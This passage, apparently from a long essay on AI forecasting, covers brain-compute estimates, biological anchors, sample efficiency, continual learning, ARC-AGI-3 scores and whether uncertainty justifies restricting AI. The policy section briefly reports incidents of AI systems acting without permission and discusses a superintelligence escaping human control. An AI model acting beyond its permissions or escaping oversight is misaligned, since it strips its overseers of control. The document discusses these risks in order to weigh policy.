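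Carlsmith relied most on a calculation from the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on his estimates the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive about 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

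As a check, he considered networks that classify images, a task that people do with part of their visual cortex. Scaling up from these networks to the whole brain gave about 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he called some of his assumptions "very made-up". He also considered learning a significant source of uncertainty, because nobody knows how much computation the changes in synapses require. He was estimating a sufficient amount, not the minimum, so a better design might need less.

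To estimate the computation in a human lifetime, a commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests multiplying Carlsmith's figures by a billion seconds, or about 31 years. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The comparison depends heavily on which figure for the brain is right:

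| Brain (FLOP per second) | 31 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compared with 31 years of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 as much |

In a comment on a post by the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime and 10^27 FLOP, about 3,300 times as much, for training runs he expected soon. His lifetime figure corresponds to roughly ten years at Carlsmith's central estimate. The runs he expected may already have happened, since the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* attributes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to what was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

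On the central estimates, machines use hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as people, but hundreds of thousands of times as much text, so the brain does more computation per word. In 13 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 × 10^15 for each of 100 million words. If Grok 4's developers used 27 trillion words, its training took about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per word, some 200 times less. The comparison is rough, because the brain also used some of its computation for seeing and moving. But it suggests that people need less data partly because they do more computation on each piece.

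### Using biological anchors to forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast when AI would transform the world. She made several guesses, which she called biological anchors, about how much computation it would take to train such a system. One was the computation in a human lifetime. Others were based on training a network about as powerful as a brain, and varied with how far ahead it had to plan. The largest was all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. She weighted the anchors and worked out when developers could afford the training. Her central forecast was the early 2050s.

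Many forecasters now think that date is too late, and Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to her assumption that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. She based this mainly on evidence from image classifiers and wrote that she had spent little time on the question. Training efficiency for leading models actually improved by about 200% a year. Together with growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

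If a human-level system needs 10^12 times as much effective computation as developers have now, they would close the gap in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or in about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. With the corrected figures, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030.

The anchors do not fix a date by themselves, because they estimate how much computation is needed for a task that nobody yet knows how to do. GPT-3, for example, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, not far from Greenblatt's figure for a lifetime, but it could not do most human jobs. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little credence for a similar reason. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, the anchor implied a substantial chance that developers could have trained a transformative system with less computation than the largest training run of 2019 used, and a large chance that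 they could have done so for perhaps $30 million to $1 billion. More computation also does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI got better returns by devoting more computation to the later stages of training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the method, argued that nobody can get good numbers from something they do not understand. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* agrees, and points out that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the forecast. This supports the forecast more than the method, since an average can look sensible even when its parts do not. Still, the errors that mattered most were in measurable trends, and better measurements have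 since corrected them.

Several more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, Cotra considered her January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete too conservative. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his central date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Simon's forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, so we can't infer from either record which way today's forecasts are wrong.

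### When a shortage of data limits machines

People can learn a language from about 100 million words with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so much more efficient learning than today's models manage is physically possible. When data are plentiful, poor efficiency mainly makes training expensive, and developers have been willing to pay. It limits what a machine can do when data are scarce and nothing can replace them.

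*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that systems which need thousands of times as much experience as people will never get enough of it in fields where data is scarce, or in any field that keeps changing. Its examples of scarce data are plausible. Few recordings of psychotherapy or business negotiations exist because both happen in private, and a factory may have a machine that appears in no videos.

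This argument would be strong if a machine had to learn each job from nothing. But a model that has read therapy textbooks and millions of ordinary conversations starts with much relevant knowledge, as a trainee therapist does. Researchers have to measure how much of that knowledge transfers to each job. The post also asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Planned Obsolescence recounts that AI systems proved dozens of specialised theorems in 2026, so the premise of that question no longer holds.

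In mathematics, a system can practise without people supplying more examples, because a program can generate problems and a proof checker can mark the answers. Much the same is true of games and much of programming. For physical tasks, developers can build a simulator. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised entirely inside its own learned model of the game and outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Another system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did badly at games where rewards are rare and finding them takes long exploration.

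Researchers have also found ways to get more out of text. The simplest is to repeat it. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns to write new documents related to those it already has. Adding these to the training text gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Before training a network on any text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple simulated grids, which required it to infer hidden rules. The network then learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster, and this preparation worked better than preparing it with ten times as much web text.

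Together, these useful gains fall far short of a factor of 270,000. Many of these methods also need less data because they use more computation, which fits the estimate that the brain does more work per word. The value of practice also depends on the quality of the feedback. A machine can rehearse a conversation with a simulated patient, but the simulation may not contain the facts that determine whether the advice would help a real person months later. The claim that there is a limit is most credible for this kind of work, where mistakes have serious consequences, results arrive slowly and nobody can generate realistic examples.

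Greenblatt expects developers to get around poor sample efficiency in many fields by using more data and computation, and by training a system once and then running many copies. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from little experience on the job. If a machine did match them while using about as much computation as a brain, developers could use the computing power they already have to give it the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes of learning. He concludes that it would very quickly become far more capable than any person.

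## Judging whether machines can keep learning after training

People usually get better at a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks language models do not, and that this will hold them back for years. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called their lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge during use, without losing old ones. Nobody yet knows whether Patel is right, so judging his claim means applying the whole procedure without the benefit of hindsight.

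### Patel's claim and his dates

Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience likes, but the models stayed much the same however he changed their instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one a page of notes about what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play.

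Patel's argument is partly a description of the models of mid-2025, which did not improve with use as people do. He also claims that AI would need to learn this way to replace most white-collar workers. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because a worker who can't build up context is not much use to a firm. Finally, he thought continuous learning would be difficult to add to existing models, since he saw no obvious way to do it. He offers no formal proof, and he does not say that machines will never learn on the job.

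He would bet at even odds that by 2028 an AI system will do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He would also bet at even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor would.

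Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on AI companies' spending. They pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he reasons would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. But this spending is weak evidence about how soon on-the-job learning will arrive, because companies have reasons to pay for the training in either case. It is cheaper to teach a common skill once and copy it than to have every copy learn it separately, as Patel concedes for browsers, and the companies have products to sell in the meantime.

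Patel's better argument is about uncommon skills. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a network could easily learn this from labelled examples. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and each job contains many such small tasks, so training a network for each one would cost more than it saved. Human workers pick them up from a few remarks by a colleague.

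In the same essay, he predicted that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the June essay that he roughly agreed about the taxes but gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems that can do a programmer's work to speed up AI research, so an advance that seems likely in 2032 would arrive soon after those systems do. Until then, developers could fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on data from its own work.

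Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build it, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. But people designed aeroplanes without being able to fly themselves. His argument is stronger if research itself requires learning from long experience. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that some research does not require this, although running a laboratory may.

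Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay but not with its view of training. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Machines judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that for many other tasks something else is the main obstacle.

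In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he is inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he expects AI to manage the tasks sooner. He points out that employers often wait years for a new employee to become profitable, whereas hardly anyone has invested that much in adapting a model to one job. He also thinks Patel could have given the model a collection of his past edits to imitate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comments in the same post that the lack of continual learning looks like a limitation that will last until somebody finds a trick. He may be right, but his comment gives no basis for estimating when that will happen.

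### What Dupoux, LeCun and Malik would build

Dupoux and colleagues make a more sweeping claim than Patel. They write that a model learns "essentially nothing" once developers release it, and that users have to adapt it through instructions or fine-tuning. They propose a three-part design modelled on how children and animals learn.

System A learns by observation. It sees part of its data, *x*_in, and predicts another part, *x*_target. Training adjusts its weights to

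minimise the average of *L*(*f*(*x*_in), *x*_target)

where *f*(*x*_in) is the prediction and *L* is the penalty for a wrong one. Next-word prediction is an example. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it has no means of choosing what to look at next, and it struggles to tell causes from correlations.

System B learns by acting. Like any reinforcement learner, it learns to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, giving less weight to later ones. It can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a clear measure of success. System A could predict the effects of actions, so that System B would not have to try them all, and System B could collect more informative data for System A.

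A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child play with it, or follow a parent's instructions. In today's AI, engineers choose in advance how a system will learn. Dupoux and colleagues propose leaving this choice to System M, a controller that monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. It would open and close connections between the system's other parts to control what data the system learns from, when it explores and when it replays memories.

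System M's rules are fixed from the start, so it does not optimise anything during the machine's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would choose those rules and the starting state of Systems A and B by measuring how well each candidate did over an entire simulated life. This would take a lot of computation, since each life gives the outer process only one data point. A million lives with a million experiences each would total 10^12 experiences.

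Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away". Programs that combine observation with action already play games at a superhuman level, but nobody has built the complete controller. The design may be good, but children's ability to switch between ways of learning does not show that a machine must do so to perform as well as a person.

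Whether their phrase "essentially nothing" is accurate also depends on what counts as learning. It is nearly accurate for the weights of most released models but not for their behaviour, because a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are developing ways for models to adapt during use, but regard these methods as minor variations on a rigid system.

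### Learning without changing the weights

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, including the user's instructions and the conversation so far. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the window and influences later answers. Patel noticed this when he wrote essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote those paragraphs, its suggestions became good. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

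Developers can extend a session by compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary, but the summary leaves things out. Patel says that Claude Code, a programming assistant, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the summary omitted the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the program as a comment, as programmers do. That would help with code, but a lot of what an experienced editor knows is hard to put into a comment.

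Written memory keeps notes in a file that the model can read in later sessions. Retrieval searches a large store of documents and copies relevant passages into the context window. It suits facts, such as a customer's address, better than skills, because someone has to have written the skill down and the search has to return it when it applies.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods, mostly on one language model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer biology questions. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all that gain was gone by the end of the biology stage. So a system can forget even if its weights never change, because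 new instructions may displace old ones.

Notes were more useful in a test with an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A model might have to create a label, rename it and attach the renamed label to a message. A file of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step tasks, the model rarely succeeded with or without the file.

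### Changing the weights

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model, for example by periodically fine-tuning it on new data. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on, and performance on the old task collapses.

A variation on the phone bill shows how this happens. Suppose domestic calls cost 1 penny a minute and foreign calls cost 3 pence. The machine predicts *w* pence a minute for every call and adds *v* pence a minute if the call is foreign. Both weights start at 0. After training on domestic calls alone, *w* is 1 and *v* is still 0. The machine then trains on one-minute foreign calls. Both weights affect the prediction equally, so training raises them equally, until *w* is 2 and *v* is 1. The machine now gets foreign calls right, but it predicts 2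 pence for a one-minute domestic call that costs 1.

The machine could have represented both tariffs, since *w* = 1 and *v* = 2 fit every call. It would have learned those values if the programmer had mixed domestic calls into the second round. Mixing old data into new training also helps large networks, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Keeping the data is not always practical, because some machines produce too much to store. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied such machines at the engineering company Bosch, which introduced new product configurations while continuing to make old ones. Across 25 configurations and five years, continual-learning methods predicted maintenance needs from sensor data better than ordinary fine-tuning or separate models for each configuration, and reduced cost-related measures by more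 than 40% compared with the alternatives. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new continual-learning feature in commercial image-recognition software from the company MVTec, which lets the software adapt to changing production environments. Both are real examples of continual learning, but the jobs involved are far narrower than an office worker's.

Language models are harder to update because they hold so many kinds of knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts, one at a time. A model could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. For example, it might repeat that the Leeds depot has closed but still send a van there. Training on varied examples of a fact worked better than training on the same sentence repeatedly. Later training often made a model stop using an earlier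 fact, but it sometimes still gave the correct statement a raised probability. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge the model still has.

A model can also retain too much of its old behaviour. Self-distillation, one of the eight methods tested in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, uses the model's previous version as a teacher, which discourages large departures from that behaviour. It was the only method to finish the sequence of tools, finance and biology with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Another experiment tested whether the model could learn facts that changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia and still know facts that had not changed. With self-distillation, the model struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

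A form of reinforcement learning worked better with the changed facts. But its accuracy fell when it had to predict from a company's annual report whether the share price would rise, a task where the feedback was mostly noise. No method was best at everything. The experiments show that there are several problems to solve, but they don't show that these problems are insoluble, and larger models may behave differently.

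Some researchers update a model's weights while it is in use. In one version, the model adjusts to each input and then returns to its original state, which prevents forgetting but also keeps it from accumulating what it learns. If the changes are permanent, they also invalidate any safety and compatibility tests the company has run, because those results apply only to the weights it tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this loss of certification a bigger obstacle than computing time. It proposes a way for a model to learn while the released file stays the same, although one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. Employers don't reassess people every time they learn something, but a change to a model may reach millions of users at once.

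### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Dupoux and colleagues suggested testing machines by comparing how many attempts machines and people need to learn a new video game. A test much like this appeared in the same month, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players get no instructions and are not told the aim, so they have to experiment, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games use no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

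The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the machine took, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², with *h* / *a* capped at 1.15

A machine that completes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. A total of 70% could mean that a machine completed every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the rest.

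At the launch in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. People could solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one completed all its levels. The human baseline is roughly the median result among people who finished a level, excluding those who gave up, so many ordinary players would score below 100%.

Scores rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
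|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of the model.

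In the standard setup, the model can keep notes that it chooses to write from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long histories. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapted one, and the adapted run cost about a third less.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that fixing both problems raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to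 a sixth. Those figures are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones in the table.

Better notes can help a system considerably. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. The models reached about 99% on the public games. The foundation does not accept scores on public games as a measure of progress, because a designer may have studied them. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used a similar method and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics processor. It saved confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected guesses in files, and did not train any weights on the test games.

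These results undermine Patel's saxophone comparison, at least for skills that consist of rules. A fixed model with good notes can learn an unfamiliar game from its own mistakes about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The results also count against "essentially nothing" as a description of behaviour, since a system with no part of the three-part design that Dupoux and colleagues recommend met a test close to the one they had proposed.

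It is unclear how much of the learning took place before the test. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. This practice would not reveal the rules of a private game, but it might teach the model what sort of rules to look for. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. OpenAI has not explained in detail how its model works, which Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds disappointing.

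The test also leaves out most of what Patel cares about. The human testers had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, and half of the attempts lasted less than eight minutes. Nobody retested the people or the machine three months later. Each game has a definite win, whereas a video editor gets vague and sometimes inconsistent comments. Marcus expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks for this reason. A perfect score therefore shows efficient learning within a session, but not that the learning lasts or builds up over a career.

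### Is continual learning necessary?

Kokotajlo tested arguments of this kind by asking whether AI needs the missing property and whether engineers will find it hard to supply. Lasting improvement is necessary by definition if the claimed limit is on learning as people learn, but if the limit is on performing as well as people, whether it is necessary depends on the job. A system does not need to remember last month to prove a theorem or find a fault in a program if everything relevant is in its training or its context window. Patel's editor and the biologist are different because part of what they need to know exists only in one workplace and keeps changing.

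For jobs like theirs, and perhaps for a large share of office work, a machine probably needs some way to retain what it learns. However, nobody has shown that it has to store what it learns in its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that instructions and notes are not enough in most of the situations it tested. But most of those tests used a small model without step-by-step reasoning, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a strong model can do much more with notes. Periodic fine-tuning could supply some of what notes can't. The machine would then be less like a human learner, but that shouldn't matter to an employer who needs good editing.

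Patel's estimate that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear is harder to assess. It depends on firms keeping their present jobs and looking for a machine to fill each one. They might instead divide the work so that a few people supply the local knowledge and machines do the rest.

### Is it difficult?

The evidence that continual learning is hard is stronger than the evidence for most claimed limits. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and have tried hard to solve it, yet in 2026 each of the eight methods still failed at something. Such a failed search is stronger evidence than a gap in knowledge. But much of the search used small networks, and if good continual learning needs a large model that can judge its own work, the early failures are weak evidence of how hard it will be now. Not knowing how the brain protects old memories adds almost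 nothing to this evidence.

Recent progress also makes long forecasts look less secure. Between March and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 70.3% on the standard setup alone. This is indirect evidence, because learning within a session differs from learning over months, but a forecaster who was sure in March that machines would be slow to learn new games would have been badly wrong. Patel's date of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028 are both still reasonable. The claim that fully autonomous learners are decades away has less support. Dupoux and colleagues base it on the difficulty of building their own design, and a simpler design may achieve much of the same result.

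### What observation would settle it

Whether the forecasts come true will be only weak evidence about which view is right. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who shares Patel's view gives on-the-job learning a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, while Kokotajlo gives it 50%. If it has not arrived by then, the likelihood ratio in Patel's favour is 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5. If it has, the ratio in Kokotajlo's favour is 2. Someone who started out giving each view a 50% chance of being right would move to 60% for Patel's view in the first case and 67% for Kokotajlo's in the second.

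A workplace experiment would be more informative. A firm could give the same work to several AI systems and several new employees for six months, with the same feedback from the same managers. The work should include local conventions that aren't in any training data, and some of these should change halfway through. The AI systems could use notes, fine-tuning or any other method, as long as no engineer retrained them by hand. A fresh copy of each AI system, without the six months' experience, would also do the final tasks, so any advantage the experienced system had over its copy would be due to learning on the job.

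The firm would also need to test for forgetting. A common measure is the system's accuracy on an old task after it has learned other tasks, minus its accuracy just after it learned the old one. If a system handled 80% of invoices correctly in January, when it had just learned the task, and 65% in June, after learning others, the result is −15 percentage points. New employees forget too, so the system would only need to forget no more than they do.

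If the AI systems improved as much as the employees, followed the changed conventions and kept their older skills, Patel's limit would no longer apply to that kind of work, whether or not any weights had changed. To refute his claim about any white-collar work, other firms would have to get the same result in very different jobs. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the next model might succeed. If strong models kept failing under several unrelated methods, even with generous budgets, that would be good evidence that continual learning is a lasting practical obstacle, but not proof that it is permanent.

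## Deciding whether the uncertainty justifies restricting AI

"Placing limits on AI" can mean asserting that there are things AI cannot do, or restricting what people may build or use. Evidence can support or refute a claim about what AI cannot do, but the decision to restrict AI does not follow from that claim. Someone who accepts the Ingenia Theorem, and so believes that machine learning will only ever produce imitations of human thought, may still want strict rules because a convincing imitation can mislead patients and voters. Someone who expects superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) within a few years may oppose rules, hoping it will cure diseases.

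If anything, the claim that AI is limited weakens the case for restricting it, because machines that can't be built can't do harm. An argument for restriction therefore has to rest on the opposite claim, that machines might soon match people. Not knowing how humans learn is very weak evidence for either claim.

### What a rule needs besides a probability

To get from a feasibility claim to a rule, a government also has to consider how large the harm would be, what the rule would cost, how much of the harm it would prevent, and whether waiting would bring useful knowledge. Leaving waiting aside for the moment, the other factors combine in a simple way:

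highest justified cost = size of harm × probability of harm × share of the harm that the rule prevents

Suppose, again for illustration, that a harm of 1,000 units has a probability of 0.02 and that a rule would prevent 30% of it. The expected harm is 20 units and the rule removes 6 of them, so the rule is worth having if its drawbacks amount to no more than 6 units. At a probability of 0.01, the limit is 3 units. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about a rule with drawbacks of 4 units because their probabilities differ by one percentage point.

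Not knowing how humans learn affects only the probability of harm. Suppose only machines that match human learning can cause the harm, such machines are as likely to be near as far off, and they would cause it with probability 0.04 if they are near. The probability of harm is then 0.02, as in the example. On the figures used earlier, not knowing how humans learn lowers the probability that such machines are near from 50% to 49%. This reduces the highest justified cost from 6 to 5.88, which would hardly ever change a decision.

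The other factors can greatly change the rule's value. If developers respond by moving abroad, the rule may prevent 3% of the harm instead of 30%, which would make it worth only 0.6. If the work moves to less careful companies, the rule may even do harm. It also deprives people of whatever they would have gained from the AI it prevents, such as getting a medicine ten years sooner.

The formula treats a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units as no worse than a certain loss of 20, but most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid risking a disaster from which they could not recover. It also leaves out who bears the losses and who benefits. Nobody can measure the probability of a harm that has never happened, so the 2% is a judgement. The formula is still useful because people who use it have to say which number they disagree about.

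### Acting early or waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended making choices that people can correct later, rather than regulating everything early.

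The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma, but it is mainly about harm that may happen before the evidence arrives, rather than control becoming harder. The speed of AI development makes the evidence dilemma worse, because a careful study may describe a model that its users have already replaced. In February 2026, the report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By November, lawyers were citing a long list of incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. These incidents don't necessarily contradict the report, which defined loss of control narrowly, but a minister who read only the report would not have known about them.

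Waiting does not produce evidence by itself. Developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, and the systems they use internally are more capable than the ones they sell. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the work. A rule that makes developers disclose what they know can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody yet knows whether stricter rules are necessary. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two other ways to cope with the dilemma. Some schemes trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

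The earlier example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the rule costs 4, and the probability of the harm is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.01. The average is 0.015, so adopting the rule now has an expected benefit of 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Suppose instead that the government waits for a study that reveals the true probability. If it is 0.02, the government adopts the rule and gains 6 − 4 = 2. If it is 0.01, the government does nothing and gains 0. The average gain is 1, so waiting for the study is better than acting at once.

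This assumes that the rule works just as well after the delay. If the delay removes a fifth of the rule's protection, the benefit in the first case falls from 6 to 4.8, the gain falls to 0.8 and the average to 0.4, so acting at once is better. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than a sixth of the protection. If the study would reveal nothing, there is no reason to wait.

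Companies have begun to propose waits themselves. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027. Linford also reports that the company asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. That wait would give outside experts enough time to test an existing model, but not to study its effects on people over several years or find out how humans learn. Its value would depend on how researchers used the time.

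### The case for precaution

The best-known recent call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support (reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Its almost 65,000 signatories include eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

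The argument for the ban is that if a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might get no second attempt. This argument does not depend on any gap in neuroscience. Makers of medicines and aeroplanes already have to show that their products are safe before they sell them. The ban would not affect the systems people use today. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call for a ban, wrote that it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

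Critics of the more extreme forms of precaution reasonably object that anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can use the formula to justify almost any rule. For example, a 0.0001 probability of a million units of harm justifies a rule with a burden of 30 units. But the same reasoning applies to disasters that a ban might cause, such as a pandemic that better AI would have helped to stop. The two sides then have to compare the probabilities of these disasters, which takes more than a frightening story.

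One practical objection is that the statement gives no way to recognise superintelligence before it is built, so an enforcement agency would have to use a substitute test, such as the amount of computation used in training. The agency would also need other countries to cooperate. And if scientists never agree, a temporary prohibition becomes permanent. Signatories could reply that this is the right outcome for a machine that nobody can show to be safe. Anyone certain that superintelligence is impossible should find the ban pointless but nearly harmless, as long as the substitute test does not catch other systems.

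### The case for restraint

Opponents of early regulation point out that a rule imposes burdens at once, while the harm it addresses may never occur. Lawmakers who guess at future dangers may guess wrong, as the commissioners did about the motor car. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination already apply, whatever tool the offender used.

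In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security, because such measures help no matter how capable AI becomes. They think drastic attempts to keep AI in a few hands could make things worse by concentrating power and creating a single point of failure.

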